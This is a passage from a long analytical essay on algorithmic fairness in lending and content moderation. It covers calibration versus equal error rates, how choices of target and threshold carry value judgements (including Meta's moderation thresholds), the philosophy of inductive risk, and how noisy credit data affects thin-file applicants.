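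Averaging across racially mixed ZIP codes shrinks the gap in delinquency between Black and white borrowers with the same score, but doesn't remove it. Suppose one ZIP code is 70 per cent Black and 30 per cent white, and another is 10 per cent Black and 90 per cent white. All the residents score 650 and fall behind at the rates Bakker and colleagues found for their race. The delinquency rates are then 57 per cent in the first ZIP code and 48 per cent in the second, so the 14-point gap between Black and white residents shrinks to about 8 points between the ZIP codes. For the gap to disappear, people of the same race with the same score would also have to repay differently in different areas, and ZIP-code averages can't separate that effect from race.

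The study sampled the general population, which may differ from people who apply for loans. Blattner and Nelson (2024) found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants, perhaps because mortgage lenders use extra information and screen applicants in other ways. VantageScore also predicts arrears on any existing account, and the most common arrears among 30-year-olds were on bills such as phone and electricity. A low score might cause some arrears by making credit more expensive. A score that underestimates a group's risk on average is not evidence that lenders treat its members fairly.

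### When approximate equality is enough

The theorem might matter less if fairness did not require exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but "nearly" leaves some room. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners may accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups. They added such tolerances to the equations and looked for combinations of error rates that remained possible. With a small margin, many models had roughly equal FPR, FNR and PPV, even when base rates differed moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this and also showed that a suitable model can be easier to find when only a few people can be selected.

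If the lender with 1,000 applicants per group had a default rate of 25 per cent instead of 40 in the second group, that group's false positive rate would be 16.7 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the first group. The 4.2-point difference would be within a five-point tolerance.

But a large disparity can look small in percentage points. If the second group's default rate is again 40 per cent, and 90 per cent of refusals are correct instead of 60, the false positive rates fall to 2.1 and 5.6 per cent. The gap is less than five points, but reliable applicants from the second group are still 2.7 times as likely to be refused. In moderation, where false positive rates are tiny, a five-point tolerance would allow almost any disparity. The disparity for the comments about homosexuality would fall well within it, although the system wrongly removes them more than four times as often as comments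 in general. A tolerance for wrongful removals therefore makes more sense as a ratio.

Some real gaps in base rates are also too large for any reasonable tolerance. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 73 per cent of Black people and 36 per cent of white people had fallen at least 90 days behind on an account in the previous four years. At those base rates, a system that missed a quarter of delinquent borrowers in each group and was right in 90 per cent of its refusals in each would refuse 23 per cent of reliable Black people and 5 per cent of reliable white people. Applicants for a particular loan may be more alike than the whole population, so each lender would need to check its own base rates.

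Other researchers have loosened the fairness conditions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), who showed when calibrated scores can produce decisions with equal error rates. By Chouldechova's identity, a refusal would then indicate a different default risk in each group. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a condition called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration and can be met together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. Whether a weaker condition is enough depends on why calibration was wanted.

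### What does the record measure?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace disagreements over metrics to beliefs about qualities nobody can observe directly. A lender wants to know how able and willing an applicant is to repay, but it sees only a credit record. One belief, "what you see is what you get", is that the record measures these qualities accurately, so differences between groups are real. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that calibration suits this view because it lets outcomes differ between groups as much as base rates do.

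The other belief, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so any difference in their records must come from how the records were made. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, one of which is more likely to be arrested for the same crime. Payday loans that reach credit files only when they go unpaid could distort lending records in a similar way. On this view, requiring equal approval rates compensates for faulty measurement. But Friedler and colleagues point out that if the groups do differ, forcing equal rates discriminates against the group that performs better.

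Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They treat the two readings alike because the mathematics is the same, but the difference matters a great deal to a lender. Approving more members of a group costs less than the scores predict if the records exaggerate the group's risk, but if the risk is real, more borrowers default and someone has to bear the loss.

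### Equal accuracy for equal risk

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with an example about coins. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label, gives it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are:

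| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| **Land heads** | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| **False positive rate** | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **False negative rate** | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **Correct among those predicted heads** | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and no other method could predict better. Yet it violates every one of the eleven statistical criteria he examines except calibration, even though the rooms have equal base rates. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for a fair prediction, although violating one may be evidence that something else is wrong. He defends calibration by arguing that without it, the same score would indicate different risks for different groups, which seems to treat people differently because of their group.

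One objection to Hedden's example is that rooms are nothing like races. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences the traits that a model uses, but he replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary for fairness. He is right about that, and his example shows that unequal error rates do not prove a prediction unfair, but it does not settle whether they are acceptable when the groups have been treated unjustly. In *People are not coins*, a summary of a paper written with Eleonora Viganò and others, Hertweck (2023) replies that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness criteria.

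Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the positive argument. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them can be badly wrong for others. For example, a lender might give 100 women and 100 men a risk score of 20 per cent, with half of each sex under 30:

| Defaults | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 30** | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 20 of 100 |
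| **30 or over** | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 20 of 100 |
| **Total** | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 200 |

A score can be calibrated by sex and by age and still correspond to a 30 per cent risk for a young woman and a 10 per cent risk for a young man. An individual's probability depends on which group they are compared with, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hu argues that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong could themselves be counted as a group.

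A defender of calibration could answer that calibration matters only for socially important groups, such as races and sexes. This is sensible in practice, but which groups count then depends on history and society, and Hedden's abstract rooms leave both out. Hu's objection does not favour equal error rates either, since she argues that the same problem affects every criterion that uses group statistics to judge fairness to individuals. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration is necessary, because people don't consider a lack of it unfair bias in ordinary hiring.

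### Equal burdens of error

Supporters of equal error rates focus on reliable applicants who are refused. In the example with 1,000 applicants per group, such an applicant could fairly object that their chance of refusal is one in three instead of one in eight because of what other people in their group would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports several versions of this view. David Grant argues that reliable people from disadvantaged groups often lack the features that would let them prove their reliability, such as an address in a prosperous neighbourhood. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably harming predictions for others.

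Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King ask whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group, and use the ratio of false positives to false negatives as evidence. The example lender passes this test when we count the people affected. It makes 100 wrongful refusals and 50 bad loans in the first group, and 200 and 100 in the second, a ratio of two to one in both. The lender may therefore weigh the two mistakes the same way for everyone and still impose a much heavier burden on reliable people in the second group.

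The system's purpose also matters, since a false positive is a harm if it leads to prison but may be a benefit if it leads to extra help. Robert Long adds that an error can harm one group more than another, and he thinks a decision-maker should then set different thresholds. A refused loan, for example, probably hurts an applicant with no savings more than one with wealthy parents. Comparing error rates doesn't capture this difference because every wrongful refusal counts the same.

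Standard fairness criteria also don't measure what happens after a refusal. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures how much rejected applicants would have to change, for instance in income or debt, to be approved. One applicant might need to earn $200 more and another $400 more. In mortgage data, rejected women would have had to change more than rejected men, even when the model met standard fairness criteria. A lender could therefore equalise its error rates across groups while rejected applicants in one group still needed to change more to get a loan.

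### Correction for unjust starting points

Both calibration and equalized odds take people's eventual behaviour as given. Someone who accepts the second reading of "we're all equal" would object that if injustice caused the extra defaults, it is unfair to let them determine who gets credit. Bakker and colleagues provide some evidence for the factual part of this argument. Income and wealth explained at most 10 to 35 per cent of the gaps in repayment between groups. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers estimated that childhood surroundings, which children don't choose, account for at least 52 per cent of the differences between hometowns. However, the evidence that these surroundings explain part of the racial gap is only suggestive, and a cause outside someone's control is not always an injustice.

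Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who holds that people should answer for their own effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. It is hard to decide when circumstance ends and choice begins. A missed phone bill at 22 may reflect carelessness, a childhood without money, or both, and a credit record does not show which.

Even if the starting points are unjust, the lender may not be the right party to correct them, and a loan that ends in default can leave a borrower worse off. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. He suggests keeping an accurate prediction and changing either the conditions behind it, for instance through reparations, or how people use it, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.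 A government would have to change the conditions, but a lender could change its thresholds on its own. If it set them by race, however, it would be treating applicants differently because of a protected trait.

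## How do the target and the threshold carry value judgements?

A lender has to decide what its model should predict and, even if it applies one threshold to everyone, where to set that threshold. A platform makes the same two decisions when it writes a rule against hate speech and chooses how sure its software must be before acting. Two people who agree on every fact about the applicants or the posts can still choose differently, because they care about different outcomes or weigh the same mistakes differently.

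### Late payments or profit?

Lenders want to know who is creditworthy, but a model can only learn to predict something that appears in the records. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls this translation "problem formulation" and gives the example of a lender that measures creditworthiness by the probability of a missed payment. Credit scores commonly predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind. A card company could instead predict how much money it will make from each customer:

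expected profit = (1 − risk) × earnings if the customer keeps paying − risk × loss if the customer doesn't

In this invented example, the company loses $3,000 on anyone who falls 90 days behind:

| Applicant | Risk of falling 90 days behind | Earnings if the customer keeps paying | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** (clears her balance every month) | 2% | $40 | −$21 |
| **Ben** (carries a moderate balance) | 8% | $400 | $128 |
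| **Cara** (carries a large balance) | 15% | $600 | $60 |

A model that predicts late payments ranks Ana as the safest of the three and Cara as the riskiest, and a company that refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent would refuse Cara. A model that predicts profit ranks Ben first and Ana last, because Ana pays no interest and the company would expect to lose money on her.

The target also determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose Ana would pay on time but the lender would make no profit on her loan. Refusing her is a false positive if the target is late payment, but a correct refusal if the target is profit. Equalized odds and calibration are both measured against the chosen target, so a model can satisfy either one while predicting the wrong thing.

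Neither target measures whether the card is good for the customer. Cara scores well under the profit model partly because she would pay so much interest, and the model leaves out the harm a default would do to her. Under the late-payment model, a woman who falls 95 days behind after an operation and then repays everything, with fees, counts as a failure, while a man who is always 60 days late counts as a success.

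Which target is better for a disadvantaged group depends on the facts. If its members have smaller savings and carry larger balances, a profit model might approve more of them than a late-payment model would, but they might also pay more in total. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), citing earlier work by Barocas and Andrew Selbst, lists several ways a target can produce a disparity. The outcome may really be more common in one group, the records may measure it less accurately for that group, or it may be harder to predict for that group from the available data. Another target may also serve an organisation's purpose equally well with a smaller disparity, so the search for a less discriminatory algorithm could include targets as well as inputs.

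### How a car finance company settled on a target

Teams rarely choose a target by comparing its effects on different groups, at least if the company that Passi and Barocas studied is typical. One of them worked in its data science team for six months in 2017. A subsidiary that they call CarCorp sold car dealers leads, which are the details of people who wanted a car loan but had low credit scores or short credit histories. CarCorp wanted to improve the leads' "quality" so that dealers would keep buying them.

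Nobody had a ready definition of lead quality. Some staff thought it depended on salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval processes, so the first plan was to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person.

That plan failed because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence approval. American law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. The company had only ranges, such as 476 to 525, for about a tenth of its leads, and different suppliers used different ranges. Then business analysts pointed out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. This simplified the work, since the team now needed only two categories, and it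 came to define "quality" as a credit score above 500.

The final target would have affected people differently from the first. Someone with a score of 480 could still have reached the dealer most willing to lend to her under the first target, but might never have reached any dealer under the final one. But the first target would also have copied dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice, while the final one might have introduced dealers to people they had tended to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't think either target is clearly fairer. It depends on whether one cares more about each person's chance of a loan or about breaking old patterns.

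The staff did not discuss any of this in ethical terms, and changed the target because of missing data, cost and convenience. The model did little better than chance for people close to the cut-off, and the company halted the project, so these effects were predicted rather than observed. The study covers one project in detail, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in others at the company. It suggests that an auditor who wants to know why a model has a particular target should ask what data the team lacked.

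### Whom should a hate speech rule protect?

In content moderation, the target is whatever the platform's policy forbids. A symmetric policy protects every group in the same way, so an insult against men counts the same as an insult against women. An asymmetric policy gives priority to the groups that suffer the worst attacks. The choice affects whose posts the platform removes and who has to read abuse.

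Facebook used a symmetric approach for years. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) reports that the company's systems treated "White people are stupid" the same as antisemitic or racist slurs. Black users complained that Facebook deleted their posts about racism, and some avoided the word "white" by writing "wipipo". Many of those deletions may have been correct under the rule. If a policy forbids insulting white people, removing an angry post that does so is not a false positive, so an error count will not show it as a problem.

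Facebook's researchers proposed a different target after two years of work, according to a *Washington Post* investigation republished by the Press Herald. They had asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 hateful posts, and almost all of the ten posts users rated worst attacked minorities. White conservatives in Southern states gave similar answers. Yet according to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90 per cent of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of expressions of contempt, inferiority and disgust aimed at white people and men, though the document's time frame is unclear. The software was good at finding common, mild insults such as "men are pigs". Facebook had also decided not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it could not distinguish friendly uses.

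The measured performance of a filter depends on the target. Suppose that, of 100 posts that break a symmetric rule, 90 are mild insults against men and ten are vicious attacks on Muslims. A filter that catches all the insults and misses all the attacks has a false negative rate of 10 per cent. If the platform considers each attack ten times as harmful as an insult, the filter misses 100 of the 190 units of harm, or 53 per cent.

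The researchers wanted the software to delete hate speech automatically only if it targeted Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. It would still delete threats of violence against anyone, and users could report everything else. Executives rejected most of this plan in February 2020 because, they said, it protected too few groups. For example, it would have ended the automatic deletion of comments against Mexicans and women. A document prepared for one executive also warned of resistance from "conservative partners". Facebook adopted only one part of the plan, and stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Dwoskin and colleagues report that this reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. Such comments still broke the written policy, which remained symmetric, but Facebook now enforced it less evenly.

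The survey supports the view that the worst hate speech on Facebook mostly targeted minorities. It does not show that people find the same words more harmful when aimed at a minority, because the posts about different groups also differed in their wording. The executives had a point about the list, since a woman facing abuse gains nothing from learning that other groups face more of it. A list designed for the United States might also fit badly in countries where different groups are vulnerable. But keeping the existing system was not neutral either, because most of its effort went to insults that Facebook's own users considered less harmful.

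In January 2025, Meta rewrote its "hate speech" policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". The policy still protects all races, religions and sexes in general terms, but it gives some groups extra protection against particular stereotypes, such as blackface, Holocaust denial and the claim that Jewish people control the media. It generally forbids insults about mental illness, but now allows them when they are based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta also dropped several earlier bans, including those on calling women household objects and transgender people "it".

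A post that calls gay people mentally ill therefore broke Meta's rules in December 2024 but no longer does, while a post that makes the same claim about Muslims still breaks them. Meta justifies the exception by citing political and religious debate about homosexuality and transgender people, as well as the casual use of words like "weird". The first reason at least explains why Meta singled out these topics. The second is weaker, because people casually call all kinds of groups weird but the exception covers only two traits.

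### From costs to a threshold

Once a model has a target, its owner has to decide how high a probability justifies a flag. The answer depends on the cost of each mistake. Write *p* for the probability that a case truly has the predicted trait, *C*wrong for the cost of a wrongful flag and *C*miss for the cost of a missed case. Flagging is a mistake only if the case lacks the trait, and leaving it alone is a mistake only if it has the trait:

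expected cost of flagging = (1 − *p*) × *C*wrong

expected cost of not flagging = *p* × *C*miss

Flagging is the cheaper choice when the first is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the threshold:

flag if *p* > *C*wrong ÷ (*C*wrong + *C*miss)

Suppose a lender gains $800 when a borrower repays and loses $7,200 when one defaults. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs the lender $800, so its threshold is a default risk of 800 ÷ (800 + 7,200), or 10 per cent. At that risk, the expected gain from approval (90 per cent of $800) and the expected loss (10 per cent of $7,200) are both $720. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a lender with ten times as much at stake on both sides would use the same one.

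The calculation leaves out the applicant's losses. If a reliable applicant who is refused has to pay $1,000 more for a loan elsewhere, a wrongful refusal costs $1,800 in total and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. If a default also costs the borrower $3,000 in fees and more expensive credit, the threshold falls to 15 per cent. All three thresholds follow from the formula, but they differ in whose losses they include, and the formula does not specify whose losses to count.

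Dollars are an imperfect measure even for the losses that do count, since losing $1,000 hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one. Posts are harder still. No price exists for the harm of hiding a news report or leaving up a threat, so platforms seldom write down the two costs. But the formula also works in reverse. Anyone who knows a threshold can calculate the ratio of costs that would justify it:

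*C*wrong ÷ *C*miss = threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

### Meta's changing thresholds

Meta lowered its threshold for hiding hateful comments after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that month that Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its system was 80 per cent certain of a violation. According to reports set out in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren, Meta first lowered the threshold to 40 per cent across much of the Middle East, then to 25 per cent for comments from users in the Palestinian territories.

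Meta confirmed part of this account to the Oversight Board, in *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. It had lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for hate speech, incitement and bullying to prioritise safety, although this meant more wrongful removals, and had not restored them by 11 December. The Board gives no figures and describes a measure that applied to content from both Israel and Gaza in all languages. It therefore confirms that Meta lowered its thresholds, but not that the threshold was lower for Palestinians.

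If the reported figures are right and the scores were calibrated, they imply these relative costs:

| Threshold for hiding a comment | Cost of a wrongful hiding ÷ cost of a miss |
|---|---|
| **80%** | 4 |
| **40%** | 0.67 |
| **25%** | 0.33 |

When Meta set its threshold for hiding comments at 80 per cent, it acted as if wrongly hiding one comment was as bad as missing four violations. After lowering the threshold to 25 per cent, Meta then acted as if wrongly hiding three comments was as bad as missing one violation, which cut the relative weight of a wrongful hiding to a twelfth of its earlier level. These ratios apply only to hiding comments, which is a milder step than deleting a post or suspending an account.

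The scores may not have been calibrated. BSR concluded after the fighting of 2021 that Meta's software was probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects. If half of the comments scored at 25 per cent really broke the rules, the implied ratio would be 1 and would have fallen only fourfold. If only a tenth did, the ratio would be one ninth and would have fallen 36-fold. Nobody outside Meta can tell which is closer. Meta may also have chosen the threshold without weighing the two kinds of error against each other, in which case the ratio describes the effect of its decision, not its reasoning.

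Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that a Meta spokesperson told the *Journal* the company had to lower the threshold in the Palestinian territories to match results elsewhere, because more comments from there broke the rules. Under the formula, a higher rate of violations does not by itself justify a lower threshold. If violations are more common in a region and the scores are calibrated, more comments will already score above 40 per cent and be hidden at the existing threshold. Lowering it makes sense only if the scores there are too low, each missed violation does more harm, or each wrongly hidden comment does less.

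Meta may instead have wanted readers in every region to see a similar number of violations. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 comments in one region score 30 per cent, and 200 of every 1,000 in another. With a threshold of 40 per cent, all these comments stay visible, including 18 violations in the first region and 60 in the second. Lowering the second region's threshold to 25 per cent hides all 200 of its comments. Readers there then see 60 fewer violations, but commenters there lose 140 comments that break no rule. Protecting people from incitement during a war may justify that, but a higher rate of violations does not automatically justify it.

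In January 2025 Meta moved in the opposite direction. *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) presented new policies as a return to the company's roots in free expression. The law and economics blog Truth on the Market (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content, and as acknowledging a trade-off. Raising a threshold from 80 to 95 per cent, for example, would imply that a wrongful removal is as bad as 19 misses, rather than 4.

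Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gave early results. Meta estimated that in December 2024 one or two of every ten removals were mistakes, excluding its actions against large-scale spam. By the end of March it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. The prevalence of most kinds of violating content stayed about the same, but on Facebook bullying rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.07–0.08 per cent of views, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 to about 0.09 per cent. Meta attributed the second increase partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

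Meta's apparently favourable results are weak evidence about thresholds, because it also switched off some error-prone systems, gave others more information and added layers of review. Extra information can reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, whereas a higher threshold reduces wrongful removals but misses more violations. The measured prevalence of violations also depends on the policy. Meta had narrowed its definition of hateful conduct in the same month, so posts that it newly allowed no longer counted as violations, however many people saw them.

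Outside counts give a worse picture. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, apparently describing the same research, reports that hateful comments targeting American politicians rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. Abuse could also have risen for political reasons, and comments about politicians are not typical of Facebook as a whole. Meta denies that the new policies fuelled a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Still, the fourfold rise is large enough to cast doubt on whether stable overall prevalence means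 that the people most often attacked are no worse off.

### Can an expert report only the probability?

Philosophers debated thresholds like these long before platforms existed. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"), argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no faults. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

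If Rudner is right, a data scientist can't defend a threshold as purely technical. Statisticians often accept a result if chance would produce one like it less than 5 per cent of the time, but Rudner noted that this level is a custom with no rigid theoretical justification. The same is true of a lender's 10 per cent threshold or a platform's 80 per cent threshold.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted that setting a threshold requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not set thresholds. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe, or unsafe, would give one of them the wrong answer.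 Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead tell the doctor and the vet the probability and let each weigh the consequences.

The rule Jeffrey called the Bayes criterion is to choose the action with the greatest expected value. The threshold formula applies this rule.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent, and the evidence for that hypothesis could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and that the difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that his account did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state their laws without probabilities.

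Credit bureaus sell the same score to many lenders, and each lender sets its own cut-off. In the study by Passi and Barocas, car dealers obtained exact scores from bureaus such as Equifax and then applied their own approval processes. Suppose an applicant's score corresponds to a 12 per cent risk of default. A lender that gains $800 if she repays and loses $7,200 if she defaults has a threshold of 10 per cent and would refuse her. A lender that gains $1,600 or loses $6,400 has a threshold of 20 per cent and would approve her. The bureau does not have to decide which lender is right. Websites that buy scores from a moderation service can also set their own thresholds.

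Jeffrey's reply therefore works for the threshold. A bureau can leave that decision to lenders, who are then responsible for it. But the bureau has still chosen what the score predicts. A lender that wants to know whether an applicant will repay a car loan may instead get the probability of serious arrears on any account, including a phone bill. Changing the cut-off will not turn this into a prediction about the car loan.

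This objection does not prove Rudner right, because he meant a narrower kind of judgement. People often cited the choice of a research problem as proof that science involves values, and their opponents replied that such choices come before the science begins. Rudner considered the argument from problem choice too weak and wanted to find a value judgement inside the scientific method itself. This distinction matters much less to an applicant than in a debate about science, because the applicant bears the consequences of the target whether the bureau chose it before or during the analysis.

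A bureau also has to decide whether to report one probability for everyone with the same score or a separate one for each racial group. Bakker and colleagues found that Black people fell seriously behind on payments more often than white people with the same score, and a single figure averages over this difference. Separate figures would be more accurate for each group, but they would mark people down for their race. A bureau told to "report the probability" would still have to choose between the two approaches, and the facts alone can't settle that choice.

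The most direct response to Jeffrey is that someone has to weigh errors before any probability exists. Heather Douglas developed the argument from inductive risk in 2000, and *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* describes this weighing as part of formulating the evidence. Suppose a credit bureau has records of 1,000 past borrowers with the same characteristics. Eighty clearly fell 90 days behind, and another 40 have an unpaid bill that the creditor calls overdue and the borrower says they never owed. The estimated risk is 12 per cent if the bureau counts the disputed bills as defaults and 8 per cent if it counts them as good accounts. A lender with a 10 per cent threshold would refuse all applicants with those characteristics in the first case and approve them in the second.

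Jeffrey could reply that the bureau should report both figures, or estimate how likely each disputed bill is to be genuine. Reporting both would be more honest, but lenders' software usually needs one number. Estimating the likelihood would require a sample of resolved disputes, and whoever resolved them would have had to decide how much proof to demand from the creditor and from the borrower. Content moderation has many more disputed cases, because the models learn whether a post is hateful from the judgement of whoever labelled it.

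## How do training data and human labels pass on inequality?

Credit scoring models learn from past borrowers' credit files and repayments, which contain less information about some groups than about others. Moderation models learn from posts that annotators have labelled, and the labels depend partly on who the annotators were. These records can lead to unequal results even when a developer chooses a sensible target and threshold.

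### Noisy scores

A risk score can be right on average for a group and still reveal little about its individual members. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 50 people have a 5 per cent risk of default and 50 have a 25 per cent risk. A score divides each group into a safer half and a riskier half. It places 90 per cent of people correctly in the group with long credit records, but only 70 per cent in the group with sparse ones.

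| | Average risk in the "safer" half | Average risk in the "riskier" half |
|---|---|---|
| **Long records** | 7% | 23% |
| **Thin files** | 11% | 19% |

If the lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 10 per cent, it approves half of the group with long records and nobody with a thin file, although the two groups contain the same risks. The scores in the table are also perfectly calibrated. The difference in approvals comes from noise, which is error that scatters the estimates around the truth without consistently raising or lowering them.

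Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted serious arrears among American mortgage applicants in the two years after they applied. They linked the credit reports of 50 million people to data on income and to estimates of race based on names and addresses. The AUC, which measures how well the score separates defaulters from other borrowers, was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

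Blattner and Nelson tested whether the design of the scoring model explains why it is less accurate for minority borrowers. The law forbids the model to use race, and minority borrowers make up a small part of the data, so it might fit the majority better. They built their own models from the files of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts about each. Training a separate model for each group barely changed the gap in accuracy, and reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally also made little difference. The separate models relied on similar facts in similar ways, so a missed payment meant much the same in both groups.

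The contents of the files mattered more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores also worked less well for people with a serious default in their past, which was also more common among minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types and calculated that 46 to 53 per cent of the gap came from the groups' different mixes of files.

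The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding payday loans, which are missing from ordinary credit files, did not narrow it. The reason may be that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but if this explanation is right, some of the gap would remain even with complete credit files.

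Blattner and Nelson estimated the effect on loans with an economic model of lenders who combine the credit score with other information. Lenders approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants and more than 50 per cent of others. If the score were equally precise for both groups, minority approvals would rise by 8 percentage points, about half the gap, even if no one's underlying risk changed.

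For low-income applicants the rise would be only 0.8 points. Noise can also lead lenders to approve risky applicants, and better information removes those approvals. In the example above, a lender with a threshold of 20 per cent would approve everyone with a thin file. If it could assess their risks as precisely as those of people with long records, it would refuse half of them. More precise scores therefore raise a group's approval rate only if noise was causing more refusals than approvals in that group.

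### Can a better algorithm make up for thin files?

Blattner and Nelson concluded that better prediction technology alone may not be enough, and that people need more opportunity to build a credit record. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, were more optimistic. They trained a machine-learning model on credit files from a representative sample of one million American households and compared it with a widely used credit score. Both predict whether a borrower will be at least 90 days late on a payment within two years.

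| AUC | Credit score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority consumers** | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| **Other consumers** | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| **Poorest fifth** | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| **Other incomes** | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The gap in accuracy fell by about half for minority consumers and by more than half for the poorest. The new model was almost as accurate on thin files as on thick ones, whereas the credit score was much less accurate on thin files. The new model also gave less weight to length of credit history, which explained 8 per cent of the variation in its rankings, compared with the 15 per cent scoring companies report for theirs.

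Albanesi and Vamossy, like Blattner and Nelson, found that ordinary scores are less accurate for minority and low-income people, in large part because of what is in their files, and that the same facts predict default in much the same way for every group. Albanesi and Vamossy say that their findings contradict Blattner and Nelson's, and the two pairs do disagree about whether thin files contain useful information that ordinary scores miss. Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models performed about as well as the commercial score and did not narrow the accuracy gap, while Albanesi and Vamossy's model performed much better than the score.

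The difference may arise because Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy included everyone with a credit file. About 85 per cent of the people in default in one quarter were still in default in the next, so part of their model's task was to predict that people who are behind tend to stay behind. That is probably easier than predicting a first default, where Blattner and Nelson found the unexplained part of the gap.

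The more accurate model also did not raise every group's ranking. In the full sample, Albanesi and Vamossy counted people as minority if they lived in a mostly Black and Hispanic ZIP code, and the model moved these people up by about one percentile. In a smaller sample matched to mortgage records, which list each borrower's race, it moved Black and Hispanic borrowers down by about one percentile relative to others. This smaller sample is closer to Blattner and Nelson's, so Albanesi and Vamossy's optimistic result is not yet good evidence about mortgages. Running both teams' models on the same applicants would be a fairer test.

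### The missing repayments

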